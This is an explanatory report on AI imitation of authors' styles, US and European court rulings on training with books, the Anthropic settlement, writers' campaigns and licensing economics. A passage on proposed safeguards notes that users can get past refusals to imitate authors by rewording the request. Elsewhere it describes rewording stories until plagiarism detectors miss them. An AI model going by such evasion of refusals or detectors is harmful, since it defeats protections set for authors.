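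The interviews took place a few weeks after the judging, and many of the writers were shaken. One called the results "deeply distressing". Another had been confident about imitating Roxane Gay and now had "doubts about my own grasp over language". A third searched their own work for something a machine could not mimic. Several decided that the value of writing lies in the process, which one described as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking".

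The researchers had sent each writer 15 pairs of excerpts beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI excerpt to another person's. No writer received a balanced sample of wins and losses, which probably made their reactions stronger.

Not every writer expected to lose their living. One thought novelists would survive because "people like to have a name attached to things". Others worried most about first-time authors, whom readers don't know yet. They wanted publishers to disclose AI use, and they wanted stronger copyright and unions. One saw little difference between AI's "homogenizing voice" and the effect of MFA programmes, which suggests that the human competitors may have had habits of their own that lost them votes.

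### Cheap, simple and derivative

AI writing is certainly cheap to produce, but whether it seems cheap in quality depends on the method and the reader. The signatories of *Against AI* call it cheap and simple, and critics often add that it is always derivative. The experts disliked prompted prose, but general readers thought it slightly better written than the human excerpts. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose. One of the writers who saw the excerpts described the person behind such prose as "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony".

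All the excerpts, including those written by humans, were derivative in style because the task was to imitate. The researchers checked the excerpts from fine-tuned models and found no copied passages. However, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models fine-tuned on an author's books can reproduce long passages from copyrighted books, so a seller who intends only to imitate may end up copying.

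The models in the experiment date from 2024, but newer ones do not always imitate well when prompted. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, to write like 100 ordinary Amazon reviewers. Software measured whether the imitation and the reviewer's own writing were close enough in style to be by the same person. Most models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by reusing sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human reviewers repeat themselves.

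That test used product reviews, with no fine-tuning, and software judged the results. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) notes that earlier research found the same limits on prompted imitation. But readers' judgements matter more for sales than software's, and the paper adds that human readers find it increasingly hard to tell AI imitations from the real thing.

In a March 2026 quiz, more than 86,000 New York Times readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's. The quiz did not test imitation of a particular author, because the newspaper had asked the AI to choose a strong piece of writing and produce a version "using its own voice", according to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026). FlowingData (2026) also points out that short passages do not need sustained coherence.

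*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a book-writing model trained on about 6,000 public-domain books. The model expands a prompt into a plan for the whole book, then into chapters and scenes, and finally into prose. It outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, although keeping a long text consistent remains a problem. The result is awkward for campaigners, because a company can improve a model's fiction with old novels that need no licence. But the model was not built to pass for a particular living author, and whether readers would accept a whole novel that imitated one is still unknown.

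### What an author can object to

Suppose a thriller writer has a well-known detective and a terse, gloomy style. American law would treat five AI-written books very differently.

| What someone sells | What the writer can object to |
|---|---|
| A book that reprints several of her pages | Copying |
| A new case for her detective, with the same name, history and habits | Copying, if the character is distinctive enough |
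| Her plot, scene by scene, in new words | Copying, if it takes detailed expression and not just a general idea |
| A new story in her style, under the seller's name | Nothing in the book itself |
| The same story with her name on the cover | The false use of her name |

Fine-tuning of the kind used in the experiment makes the fourth book easy to produce. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy novelist who accidentally published a prompt asking AI to emulate another writer's style. Readers found that embarrassing, but the imitated writer would have no copyright claim unless the novel also copied protected expression.

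An author might still object to the copying of her books for fine-tuning. The company that made the copies may need a fair-use defence, and the US Copyright Office has said that "material stylistically similar" to the training works can contribute to market harm. Similarity of style would then count as evidence in judging the copying, even though nobody owns a style.

Using a writer's name is a separate issue from imitating their style, and the writer may not need to show that anyone copied a book. In April 2026 the Chinese author Liu Liangcheng discovered that a student textbook had almost included an AI-generated article in his style under his name, and he called for legal protection, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Text Falsely Attributed to Liu Liangcheng Nearly Published in Educational Materials* (2026). The false credit would have misled students and damaged his reputation even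 if the style had been nothing like his. British novelists in the Cambridge survey also complained about books under their names on Amazon that they had not written.

A service can also use a writer's name commercially without selling a book. The writing tool Grammarly offered paying users "Expert Review", which presented AI-generated feedback under the names of real people. Those named included Stephen King and Steven Pinker, and none appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. The journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that the tool used her name. She sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026).

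Angwin says Grammarly stopped her from "controlling the commercial use" of her name. If Grammarly had offered the same advice from an unnamed "investigative journalist", that complaint would not apply. A ban on false names therefore protects an author's reputation and prevents some lost sales, but does not stop the sale of unnamed imitations.

### Whether the law should protect style

Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, who describes style as "a constellation of expressive choices". Each choice may be free for anyone to use, but Sobel argues that the combination could deserve protection. In a somewhat similar way, copyright can already protect an anthology editor's selection and arrangement of other people's poems.

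Supporters also stress how much effort imitation used to take. The American author Benjamin Nugent spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. Few writers attempt this, progress is slow, and many end up with a voice of their own. After a few hours of fine-tuning, a model can produce imitations indefinitely.

The judge in Andrea Bartz's case was not persuaded by a similar comparison. He imagined someone who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles, asked whether that would break copyright law, and answered, "Of course not." Chakrabarty and Dhillon give the campaigners' usual reply, that "humans read; AI systems copy". That is a reason to regulate the copying, but it does not show that anyone should own the style.

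Ownership of style would cause trouble for human writers. Critics have called Sally Rooney "Salinger for the Snapchat generation", and she has named J. D. Salinger's *Franny and Zooey* as an influence. If Salinger's estate owned his style and sued her, a court would have to decide how much of it she had used. V. S. Naipaul, who began by trying to sound like P. G. Wodehouse, could have faced a similar claim. Estates and famous authors could afford to sue, while most beginners could not afford to defend themselves.

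Parody would be especially vulnerable, because a parody fails unless readers recognise its target. Legislators could exempt parody and pastiche, as British copyright law already does to some extent, but a young writer who seriously imitates Saunders might fit neither exemption. Genres also depend on writers sharing a style. The clipped narration of hard-boiled detective stories came from particular authors, and a right to own it would have stopped others from turning it into a genre.

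Chakrabarty and colleagues propose narrower rules. They argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's collected works to emulate that author should not be fair use. For general models, they suggest either safeguards that block imitations of individual authors, except parodies, or a duty to disclose prominently that AI produced the text. They admit that users can avoid a refusal by rewording the request.

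The rule on fine-tuning is the most promising of these, because it targets what the imitator does with the books. It would still allow a parodist to read Saunders and write without AI, and a novelist to fine-tune a model on her own work, provided she still holds the rights. The rule would be hard to enforce, since detectors missed nearly all the fine-tuned excerpts and an author may never learn that the model exists. The safeguards on general models are riskier for other writers, because they would rely on software to identify parody.

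### Letters against imitation

Most of the campaigns concern only training. Ishiguro signed the *Statement on AI Training*, as Publishers Weekly (2024) reported, and Saunders and Jonathan Franzen joined "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which the Authors Guild promoted to its members. Both campaigns oppose only unlicensed training. The researchers fine-tuned models on all three authors' complete works. If they had bought licences from the authors' publishers, neither campaign's objection would have applied to the same imitations.

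In its 2023 letter, the Authors Guild addresses imitation but asks for payment for AI output rather than a ban. None of the seven pledges in *Against AI* specifically addresses imitation.

Chinese web novelists have put imitation at the centre of their campaign. They publish long serials on commercial platforms, where rivals have long copied one another's plots. On 8 June 2026 a popular author with the pen name Huishuohua de Zhouzi posted a letter against plagiarism. More than 300 writers signed it that day, including Maoni, the author of *Joy of Life*, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (2026). The total later passed 1,200, as Ji (2026), in *Chinese web writers stand up against AI plagiarism to protect originality*, reported. The letter has four requests:

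1. Authors should write original work and never plagiarise.
2. They should clearly credit any distinctive setting, plot device or line they borrow.
3. Platforms should review books more strictly and handle complaints better.
4. Readers should help to expose plagiarism.

The writers object to *xigao*, literally "washing a manuscript", which means rewording a story until plagiarism software no longer detects the copying. People used to do this by hand. The novelist Hu Yiping told Ji that she spent more than half a year developing a fictional world, then found AI-generated stories using all her ideas. If someone makes a dozen such versions of one novel, she said, gathering evidence against each is exhausting.

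The signatories accept that the line between ideas and expression makes these cases hard to win. Lawsuits are also slow and pay little. In a report on short video dramas that copy web fiction, Sixth Tone says a case can last nearly two years, while compensation for a short novel might be 3,000 yuan, or about $420. Some organised operations can be prosecuted under criminal law. In May 2026 Shanghai's high court publicised a case in which people who had run a paid AI rewriting and posting service received sentences of 18 to 22 months, some of them suspended.

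The second request is stricter than copyright, because it asks writers to credit ideas that the law lets them take freely. It is less restrictive than a right to own a style, because anyone who gives credit may borrow, though bulk rewriters will not give it. The novelist Yu Mo supported the letter but told the Yangtse Evening Post that a writer may remember a sentence without remembering which book it came from.

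Credit is also hard to assign in a genre that depends on sharing. Wang, in *反抄袭,重在维护原创生态*, explains that web novelists have long reused common settings and character types, as long as each develops them in an original way, and that this has helped new genres appear. AI reuses the same material much faster. Some platforms now use software that compares plots and relationships between characters as well as wording. Such software could catch a reworded copy of Hu's novel, but it might also flag two independently written novels in which a betrayed heroine wakes up ten years earlier and takes revenge.

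The platforms have mixed motives. Wu (2026), in *网文界集体倡议永不抄袭 相关平台也要自律*, accuses some of relaxing their checks or even protecting plagiarists to keep traffic. Sixteen platforms had signed a pact against rewriting in April 2025, more than a year before the letter. In February 2026 one of the largest, Fanqie Novel, acted against 855 accounts, some of which had been updating hundreds of stories a day.

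In August the platform Qidian removed a large batch of AI-written novels, including hits by established authors, according to NetEase Technology (2026). This was a stronger step than deleting spam, because removing successful books costs a platform money. But Qidian was acting against the use of AI, which is a different offence from stealing a plot. Rewording Hu's novel by hand would go against the letter's first request but not a ban on AI, while using AI to write an original story would break only the ban.

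## What courts have decided about training on books

The letters' signatories treat unlicensed training as unlawful. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco, ruling within two days of each other, each found that the AI company before him had made fair use of the authors' books when it trained its models. But one judge sent the company to trial over piracy, and the other wrote that most companies in the same position should lose. Other judges do not have to follow either ruling.

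### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic asked Judge William Alsup to rule before trial that fair use excused its copying of Andrea Bartz's novels and the other plaintiffs' books. In his order of 23 June 2025 for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup divided the copying into three uses and judged each separately.

Alsup found that the training was fair use. The authors argued that Anthropic did not need their books, but he held that the copying only had to be "reasonably necessary". He reasoned that because a model needs billions of words, using any one book was "about as reasonable as the next". Under this approach, companies have to justify copying the collection as a whole, rather than each book as the Authors Guild wants. Alsup also assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright does not entitle authors to the fees.

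Alsup found the scanning of purchased books fair for a narrower reason. Each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed, and the company kept the files to itself. Under the ruling, a company can buy a second-hand copy of *The Lost Night* for a few dollars, scan it and train a model on it without paying Bartz anything.

Anthropic argued that it was justified in downloading pirated books because it wanted them for training. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use, because the company had kept millions of pirated books "forever", including books it had decided not to train on. Each pirated copy also replaced one that Anthropic could have bought. He doubted that any company could justify downloading pirated copies of books that were on sale, even if it trained on them at once and then deleted them, but he did not rest his decision on that view. He ordered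 a trial on the pirated library and the damages. He wrote that buying a book after stealing it would not excuse the theft, though it might reduce the damages.

Alsup wrote in the ruling that it would have been "a different case" if Claude had given users infringing copies of the books.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on a claim by thirteen authors, including Junot Díaz, Andrew Sean Greer and the comedian Sarah Silverman, against Meta, which makes the Llama models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) recounts how Meta first tried to buy licences, with its head of generative AI discussing spending up to $100 million. But authors had usually kept the rights to license their books for AI training, so publishers could not sell them, and no organisation could license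 them collectively. In spring 2023, after the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from LibGen. It then confirmed that LibGen held most of what certain publishers could have licensed, and gave up on licensing. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books from shadow libraries.

Chhabria began by asking whether companies break the law when they train on protected works without permission, and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". He still ruled for Meta because of what the authors had argued and what they had failed to prove.

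Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative. But he rejected the argument, which OpenAI now makes too, that a model takes only unprotected patterns from a book. Those patterns concern word choice, word order and syntax, which he described as how people express their ideas. The second fair-use factor, the nature of the work, therefore favored the authors, but it rarely decides a case. They needed a clear win on the fourth factor, market harm, and Chhabria considered three ways they might have achieved it.

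The first argument was that Llama could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them, even with prompts designed for the purpose. The second was that Meta had deprived the plaintiffs of licence fees. Chhabria dismissed this as circular, since anyone who makes a fair use of a book avoids paying a fee for it. The third was market dilution. Chhabria disagreed sharply with Alsup about this and called his comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren "inapt". He thought AI-generated novels might prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from selling enough books to keep writing.

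The authors had hardly mentioned dilution. It was missing from their complaint and from their own request for judgment, and their evidence amounted to a few pages in an expert's report about AI books on Amazon. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, but it had produced expert evidence that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales, and the authors offered no data in reply. Chhabria listed what they had left unanswered:

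1. Could Llama write such books, or would it soon be able to?
2. Did the AI books compete with the plaintiffs' own, such as Silverman's memoir?
3. How many sales did the competition cost them?
4. How much weaker would the competition be if Meta had trained Llama without copyrighted books?

The Amazon sales research published since then helps answer the third question, at least for self-published genre fiction. It does not answer the fourth, which is the hardest to study because it requires a comparison with a model that nobody has built. The choice of plaintiffs also matters, because Chhabria expected typical romance and spy novels to suffer most and books that people buy for the author's name to suffer least. A little-known romance novelist with falling sales might therefore have a better claim than a famous author, even though famous authors attract attention to a lawsuit.

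The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria held that a court must consider a download in light of its eventual purpose, so Meta's downloads were also fair use because Meta made them to train Llama. He would have counted it against Meta if the downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example through advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this. The facts partly explain the difference, since Anthropic kept a permanent library for any use that might come up. But Alsup also doubted that training could ever excuse a pirated copy, whereas Chhabria held that it excused Meta's. His ruling contradicted the Authors Guild's prediction, made less than two years earlier in its 2023 letter, that no court would excuse such copying.

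Chhabria left open one piracy claim, that Meta had distributed books to others when it torrented them. Torrenting is a form of file sharing in which a user's computer may upload pieces of a file to strangers while it downloads the rest. Distributing copies is a separate infringement from making them, and neither side had yet asked him to rule on it.

Chhabria gave little weight to the warning that a loss for Meta would stop AI development. A company that loses on fair use can usually carry on if it pays for a licence, and he thought publishers and authors would soon arrange to sell licences in bulk if companies had to buy them.

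### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. US law lets a copyright owner claim a fixed sum per work without proving a loss, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In September 2025 Alsup gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, which eventually covered 482,460 books. At the statutory rates, damages for that many books could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion.

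*Federal Court Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that the settlement money is for books that Anthropic took from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. A book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions help explain why fewer than half a million books were eligible, although Anthropic had pirated more than seven million files. They excluded many foreign and self-published authors, who often never register their books, even though Anthropic had copied those books in the same way.

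Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91 percent, by the 30 March 2026 deadline, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). The owners of fewer than 0.5 percent of the books opted out. Alsup had stopped hearing cases by then, and his successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the settlement gave authors and publishers "meaningful relief".

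The authors' lawyers had asked for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101,561,111, plus almost $3 million in expenses, and set aside $18.2 million for the cost of handling claims, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Bartz v. Anthropic granted final approval by the court* (2026). The cut in fees was worth about $178 a book. What remains for each book, before interest, is:

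payment per book = ($1.5 billion − fees − expenses − claims costs) ÷ number of books

The result depends on whether the money for unclaimed books goes to the people who filed claims. For books from trade publishers, the author and publisher split the money evenly unless their contract says otherwise. The table uses one such book as an example.

| | Divided among all 482,460 listed books | Divided among the 440,490 claimed |
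|---|---|---|
| Share of the $1.5 billion | $3,109 | $3,405 |
| After fees and costs | $2,855 | $3,127 |
| Author's half | $1,427 | $1,563 |
| First instalment, about 70 percent | $999 | $1,094 |

The widely reported figure of $3,000 a book is therefore about twice what a traditionally published author can expect. Self-published authors, and those who have got their rights back, can claim the whole amount. Even half is about a seventh of what the typical full-time American author earned from books in 2022. But it is a single payment, and the books AI competes with may go on losing sales for years.

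The first payments to claimants are expected in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site. The rest will follow after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement. Two law firms that received no share of the attorneys' fees filed one of them, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

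Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but did not have to retrain the models that had used them. The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct with the listed books. It does not license future training, and authors can still sue if Claude reproduces their work. It also ended the case before an appeal court could review Alsup's decision that the training was fair use. The settlement is the largest known copyright recovery, but under Alsup's ruling AI companies could avoid a similar payout by training on lawfully acquired books.

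### Authors who opted out

Some authors thought the settlement too small. In December 2025, six who had opted out, led by John Carreyrou, who wrote *Bad Blood*, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity over pirated books. Publishers Weekly reported that they told the court the settlement's $3,000 was only 2 percent of the legal maximum of $150,000. They are asking for that maximum from each company, or $900,000 per book. They sued together but want separate jury trials. Their lawyers are paying the costs in return for 35 percent of any award.

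An author who owned the whole claim and won the maximum from Anthropic would keep $97,500, compared with about $2,855 from the settlement. On those figures, opting out is worthwhile if the chance of winning the maximum is above 3 percent. But a jury could award as little as $750, leaving the author less than $490, and a judge who agreed with Chhabria about downloads might award nothing. Authors did not have to opt out to bring the claims against the other five companies, because the settlement released only Anthropic.

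All six are nonfiction writers, but a novelist could bring the same claim, since it concerns how the companies obtained books and does not depend on whether AI text has reduced anyone's sales.

### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York litigation that drew 56 amicus briefs could produce the next major ruling on books. It combines lawsuits from several federal districts. The plaintiffs include George R. R. Martin, Jodi Picoult and the Authors Guild, as well as the New York Times, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. The authors want to represent a class of book copyright owners, but Judge Sidney Stein had not certified it by 20 November 2026, Kang reports. A ruling before certification binds only the named plaintiffs, as Chhabria explained in his order, so other authors could still sue if OpenAI won now.

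Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to copy their pages. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken through a technical barrier by ignoring its file. Stein has already dismissed that claim, because such instructions "are merely requests". Under this ruling, an American author who posts a robots.txt file has not created a technical barrier to copying.

Documents from the authors' case against Microsoft and OpenAI became public on 17 September 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Unsealed Briefs in Authors' Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026), they show that senior executives knew mass book piracy was illegal and would put authors out of work. Microsoft answered in October that OpenAI had downloaded LibGen and Books3 for transformative training, and that Microsoft itself had downloaded nothing (PayAuthors, *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors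 summary judgment*, 2026). The public version of Microsoft's brief is redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check either account.

The executives' state of mind may matter less to fair use than the Guild's announcement suggests. Alsup and Chhabria both doubted that a company's bad faith should count, since judges are supposed to look at what a copier did with a work. The executives' knowledge becomes important if the authors win, because it could make the infringement wilful and raise the maximum award to $150,000 a book. Microsoft's defence of the downloads resembles Chhabria's reasoning, while the authors need Stein to reason more like Alsup.

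The authors in this case have better evidence of copying than the plaintiffs had against Meta. Their expert extracted 437 word-for-word passages from 43 of 212 books, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). Microsoft replied that logs from its Copilot assistant contained no such passages for 202 of the books. Both findings can be true because ordinary users rarely try to extract a book.

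Microsoft also told Stein that print sales of 125 of the books, all published before 2017, fell more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot appeared than before. That is evidence against a sudden loss for these books, but weak evidence against dilution in general. A book's sales usually drop quickly at first and then level off, so the decline might have slowed because the books were getting older. The figures also leave out ebooks, the format in which researchers have found the most AI-generated competition, and new authors, whom Chhabria thought most at risk.

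The two sides finished their written arguments in November. Stein will now schedule a hearing and then decide, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), which gives no date for a ruling. The losing side can appeal.

### Rulings on other works and in other countries

In February 2025, a Delaware judge rejected Ross Intelligence's claim that it was fair use to train a legal research tool, which found court opinions, on material from its rival Thomson Reuters. Ross appealed. Alsup thought the decision was little help to novelists, because the tool generated no new text and competed directly with the product it was trained on.

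European judges do not apply fair use, so the same facts can lead to a different result. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society, over nine song lyrics. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in the weights was itself copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. Alsup had assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books, yet he ruled that the training was fair use. The German reasoning would do more for a poet whose short, often-quoted poems a model can recite than for a novelist whose book the model has barely memorised.

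The High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion that month in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. British novelists could face the same obstacle with a model trained in the United States.

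Two other European cases concern text. French authors' and publishers' organisations sued Meta in Paris in March 2025 over its use of books. The following month, a Hungarian court sent the EU's Court of Justice questions about Google's chatbot and a news publisher's articles. The Court's answers bind courts in every member state.

### The letters' claims in court

American judges have so far been more willing to penalise the theft of books than to require permission for training on them. The table compares the main claims in the letters with the two California rulings on books.

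| Claim | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a book requires permission | Rejected | Rejected for these thirteen authors, though probably right in most cases |
| Companies may not take books from pirate sites | Accepted for a permanent library | Rejected for downloads made for training |
| Authors are owed the licence fees they lost | Rejected | Rejected |
| Competition from AI books counts as harm | Rejected | Accepted in principle, but the authors had no evidence |
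| Models draw on authors' expression as well as facts | Assumed, but the training was still fair | Accepted, but the training was still fair |
| Authors have a claim over their style | Undecided | Rejected |

Neither judge considered the Guild's demand for payment whenever a model's output draws on a writer's work, even if the output doesn't infringe copyright. Authors would have to get such payment through a contract or new legislation.

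## What writers have obtained: licences, publishers' promises and government policy

The campaigners have had more success stopping governments from weakening copyright than changing what AI companies and publishers do. These were the results of their main demands by December 2026.

| Demand | Addressed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | AI companies | Partly met: some buy licences, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta defend training without them |
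| Payment for past training | AI companies | Partly met: Anthropic's settlement pays for pirated copies of some books |
| Payment for output that infringes nothing | AI companies | Refused: OpenAI argues that copyright does not cover such competition |
| Credit for authors | AI companies | Largely ignored |
| Removal of works used without permission | AI companies | Partly met: Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated files but did not have to retrain its models |
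| A pledge never to release machine-made books | Large US publishers | Ignored by most; Simon & Schuster replied without making the pledge |
| No replacement of staff or human narrators | Large US publishers | Largely ignored; Penguin Random House has used some synthetic voices |
| No opt-out exception for AI training | UK government | Met for now |
| Disclosure of the works used in training | UK government and Parliament | Refused so far |
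| A right to refuse and to agree a price | Australian government | Partly met: ministers rejected an exception but have considered payment schemes that bypass consent |
| Protection of authors' copyright | US Congress | Not met: judges still decide training cases under fair use |
| Stricter action against plagiarism | Chinese web-fiction platforms | Partly met: Qidian removed a batch of AI-written novels |

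### Three ways to license a book

HarperCollins was the first of the five largest US publishers to announce a deal for AI training. In November 2024 it agreed to license some of its older nonfiction to a company that Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that the company pays $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, and that the author and publisher split the money evenly. HarperCollins includes a book only if the author opts in, and pays the author's half on top of royalties. The company also agreed to limit word-for-word output and not to train on pirated books.

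These terms provide the permission and payment that the Authors Guild had asked for the year before. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, welcomed the opt-in but had doubts about the even split. Most authors with trade publishers have kept the right to license their books for training, so HarperCollins was taking half the payment for a right it usually did not own. The Association of American Literary Agents reminded its members that an early royalty rate for ebooks had quickly become the industry standard.

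Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said most of the agency's authors were uneasy, partly because they did not know who the buyer was. He questioned the three-year term, since a company cannot easily remove a book's influence from a trained model. The limit helps authors only if the company must stop using the model when the term ends, or wants to train a new model on the book. The author Daniel Kibblesmith called the offer he received for a picture book "abominable".

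Academic publishers have sold far more. Wiley reported $49 million in revenue from AI deals in its 2026 financial year, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). Some of these publishers did not let authors refuse, though Cambridge University Press asked 20,000 authors for permission, The Bookseller reported. Novelists have had fewer offers. When HarperCollins announced its deal, Simon & Schuster said it was not in talks to license books for training, and Hachette said it had not licensed any.

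Authors can also offer their books through Created by Humans, an online marketplace that opened in January 2025 in partnership with the Authors Guild. Rasenberger sits on its advisory board, though authors do not run it. The Guild receives 1 percent of the fees of authors it brings in. The marketplace's supporters include the novelist Viet Thanh Nguyen and the journalist Susan Orlean. Orlean said in NPR's *Major authors hope new AI licensing site will help them keep control* (2025) that learning of the unauthorised training felt like finding that someone had photocopied her book and sold the copies "at great profit".

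The Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Created by Humans AI Licensing Platform* explains how a sale works:

1. The author chooses which books to offer, for which uses and with what restrictions.
2. Created by Humans negotiates with an AI company. The author cannot set the price.
3. The author receives a notice naming the buyer, the restrictions and the approximate fee, and has seven days to decline.
4. If the author does nothing, the licence takes effect.

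Authors choose whether to list a book on the marketplace, and each deal for a listed book then goes ahead unless they opt out. An author who misses the notice of a deal could be committed for a long time, because some training licences last as long as the copyright. Authors must also waive some of their rights to credit, since a model cannot always cite its sources.

Created by Humans sells licences for reference as well as training. Under a reference licence, which the company has to renew, an AI system looks up passages in a book when it answers a question. This could provide steady income for the author of a medical handbook, but few people need a chatbot to look up facts in a romance novel, so training licences may matter more to novelists. Friedman reported that each training licence would cover a single model, so a company would have to pay again for its next one. Friedman also reported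 that the marketplace had sold no licences when it launched.

Britain's collective licence is meant for people who cannot negotiate direct deals, according to ALPSP (2025), an association of scholarly publishers. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which already sells licences for photocopying, developed it with ALCS and Publishers' Licensing Services, the equivalent body for publishers. The licence covers training, fine-tuning and looking up text to answer questions. The agency's Serena Dederding told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tended to be between the larger AI developers and the larger publishers and news organisations.

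The agency had planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but the first phase did not open until March 2026. According to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*, it invited publishers to opt in and promised AI companies paid access to an online store of texts. No company has to buy the licence, and a developer that trains its models abroad has little legal reason to do so.

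| | HarperCollins deal | Created by Humans | UK collective licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 a title | Negotiated for each deal | No price given at launch |
| Term | Three years | Varies; sometimes the full length of copyright | Unclear |
| Consent | Author opts in | Author opts in, then has seven days to decline each deal | Publisher opts in |
| Author's share | Half | 80 percent, less any publisher's share | Unclear |

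### How many licences would make a living

In its 2023 appeal for signatures, the Authors Guild's *Sign Our Open Letter to Generative AI Leaders*, the Guild said it wanted a licensing system that would bring writers money "on an ongoing basis". An author's yearly income from such a system would be:

income = number of titles × number of buyers × author's fee per title ÷ years each licence lasts

Under the HarperCollins terms, licensing one title to one buyer earns the author $2,500 over three years, or about $833 a year. The table shows how many titles an author would need to license to match the typical full-time American author's income of $10,000 from books, or $20,000 with related work, if the buyer renewed every licence at the same price. The second row is a hypothetical case in which Created by Humans sells licences for the same $5,000 for authors who share nothing with a publisher.

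| Terms | Author's income per title per year | Titles needed for $10,000 a year | Titles needed for $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of $5,000, for three years | $833 | 12 | 24 |
| 80 percent of $5,000, for three years | $1,333 | 8 | 15 |

An author with only one eligible book would need eight consecutive HarperCollins licences, lasting 24 years in total, to earn the $20,000 that the typical full-time author makes in a year. An author with four books could earn that much every year if six companies paid the same rate for each book and kept renewing. A licence that never expires is worth much less over a career because it brings in no renewal fees, so the author would have to sell eight new ones at $2,500 each year to earn the same income.

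The fee means more to people who earn little from writing. American authors, including part-time ones, earned a median of $2,000 a year from books, so $833 a year would raise that by about 42 percent. Rasenberger pointed out that an author with ten HarperCollins titles could get "meaningful money", which would be $25,000 to cover three years.

These calculations may overstate what novelists would receive, because the $5,000 was for selected nonfiction. Poets & Writers' *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off* reports that Trip Adler, the founder of Created by Humans, expected payments of hundreds to thousands of dollars per deal. Companies can instead buy and scan second-hand books, as Judge Alsup's ruling allows. The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training* describes court documents alleging that Apple expanded its scanning project after working out that scanning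 cost less than licensing ebooks.

If Judge Stein rules that OpenAI needed no permission, authors will have much less bargaining power, though a company might still pay for a licence to get clean files or avoid a lawsuit. A ruling for the authors would probably raise licence prices.

### Dividing the money

Adler expected authors' pay to follow their sales, while HarperCollins pays the same for every title. If an AI company paid $500,000 to license 100 novels, equal fees would give each novel $5,000. If one of those novels had sold as many copies as the other 99 combined, fees proportional to sales would give it $250,000 and the others an average of about $2,525.

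Equal fees are better for poets, literary novelists and most other writers. They also seem to better reflect what the company is buying, since a model can learn as much from a well-written novel that sold 500 copies as from one that sold a million. Judge Chhabria expected competition from AI to hurt little-known authors most, so equal fees would send more of the money to the writers likely to need it.

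However, equal fees reward anyone who can produce many titles. At $5,000 each, Coral Hart's 371 AI-assisted romances would bring in about $1.9 million. A developer choosing books one by one would probably leave them out, but a collective body would need rules about which books qualify. Payment by sales makes mass production less profitable, because most mass-produced books sell very few copies.

A collective body could divide half the money equally and half by sales. In the example, the bestselling author would get $127,500 and the others about $3,760 each. This would still pay most authors more than dividing it all by sales, and it might persuade bestselling authors to join. A company may not want a collective licence without them.

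### Whether a fee can replace lost readers

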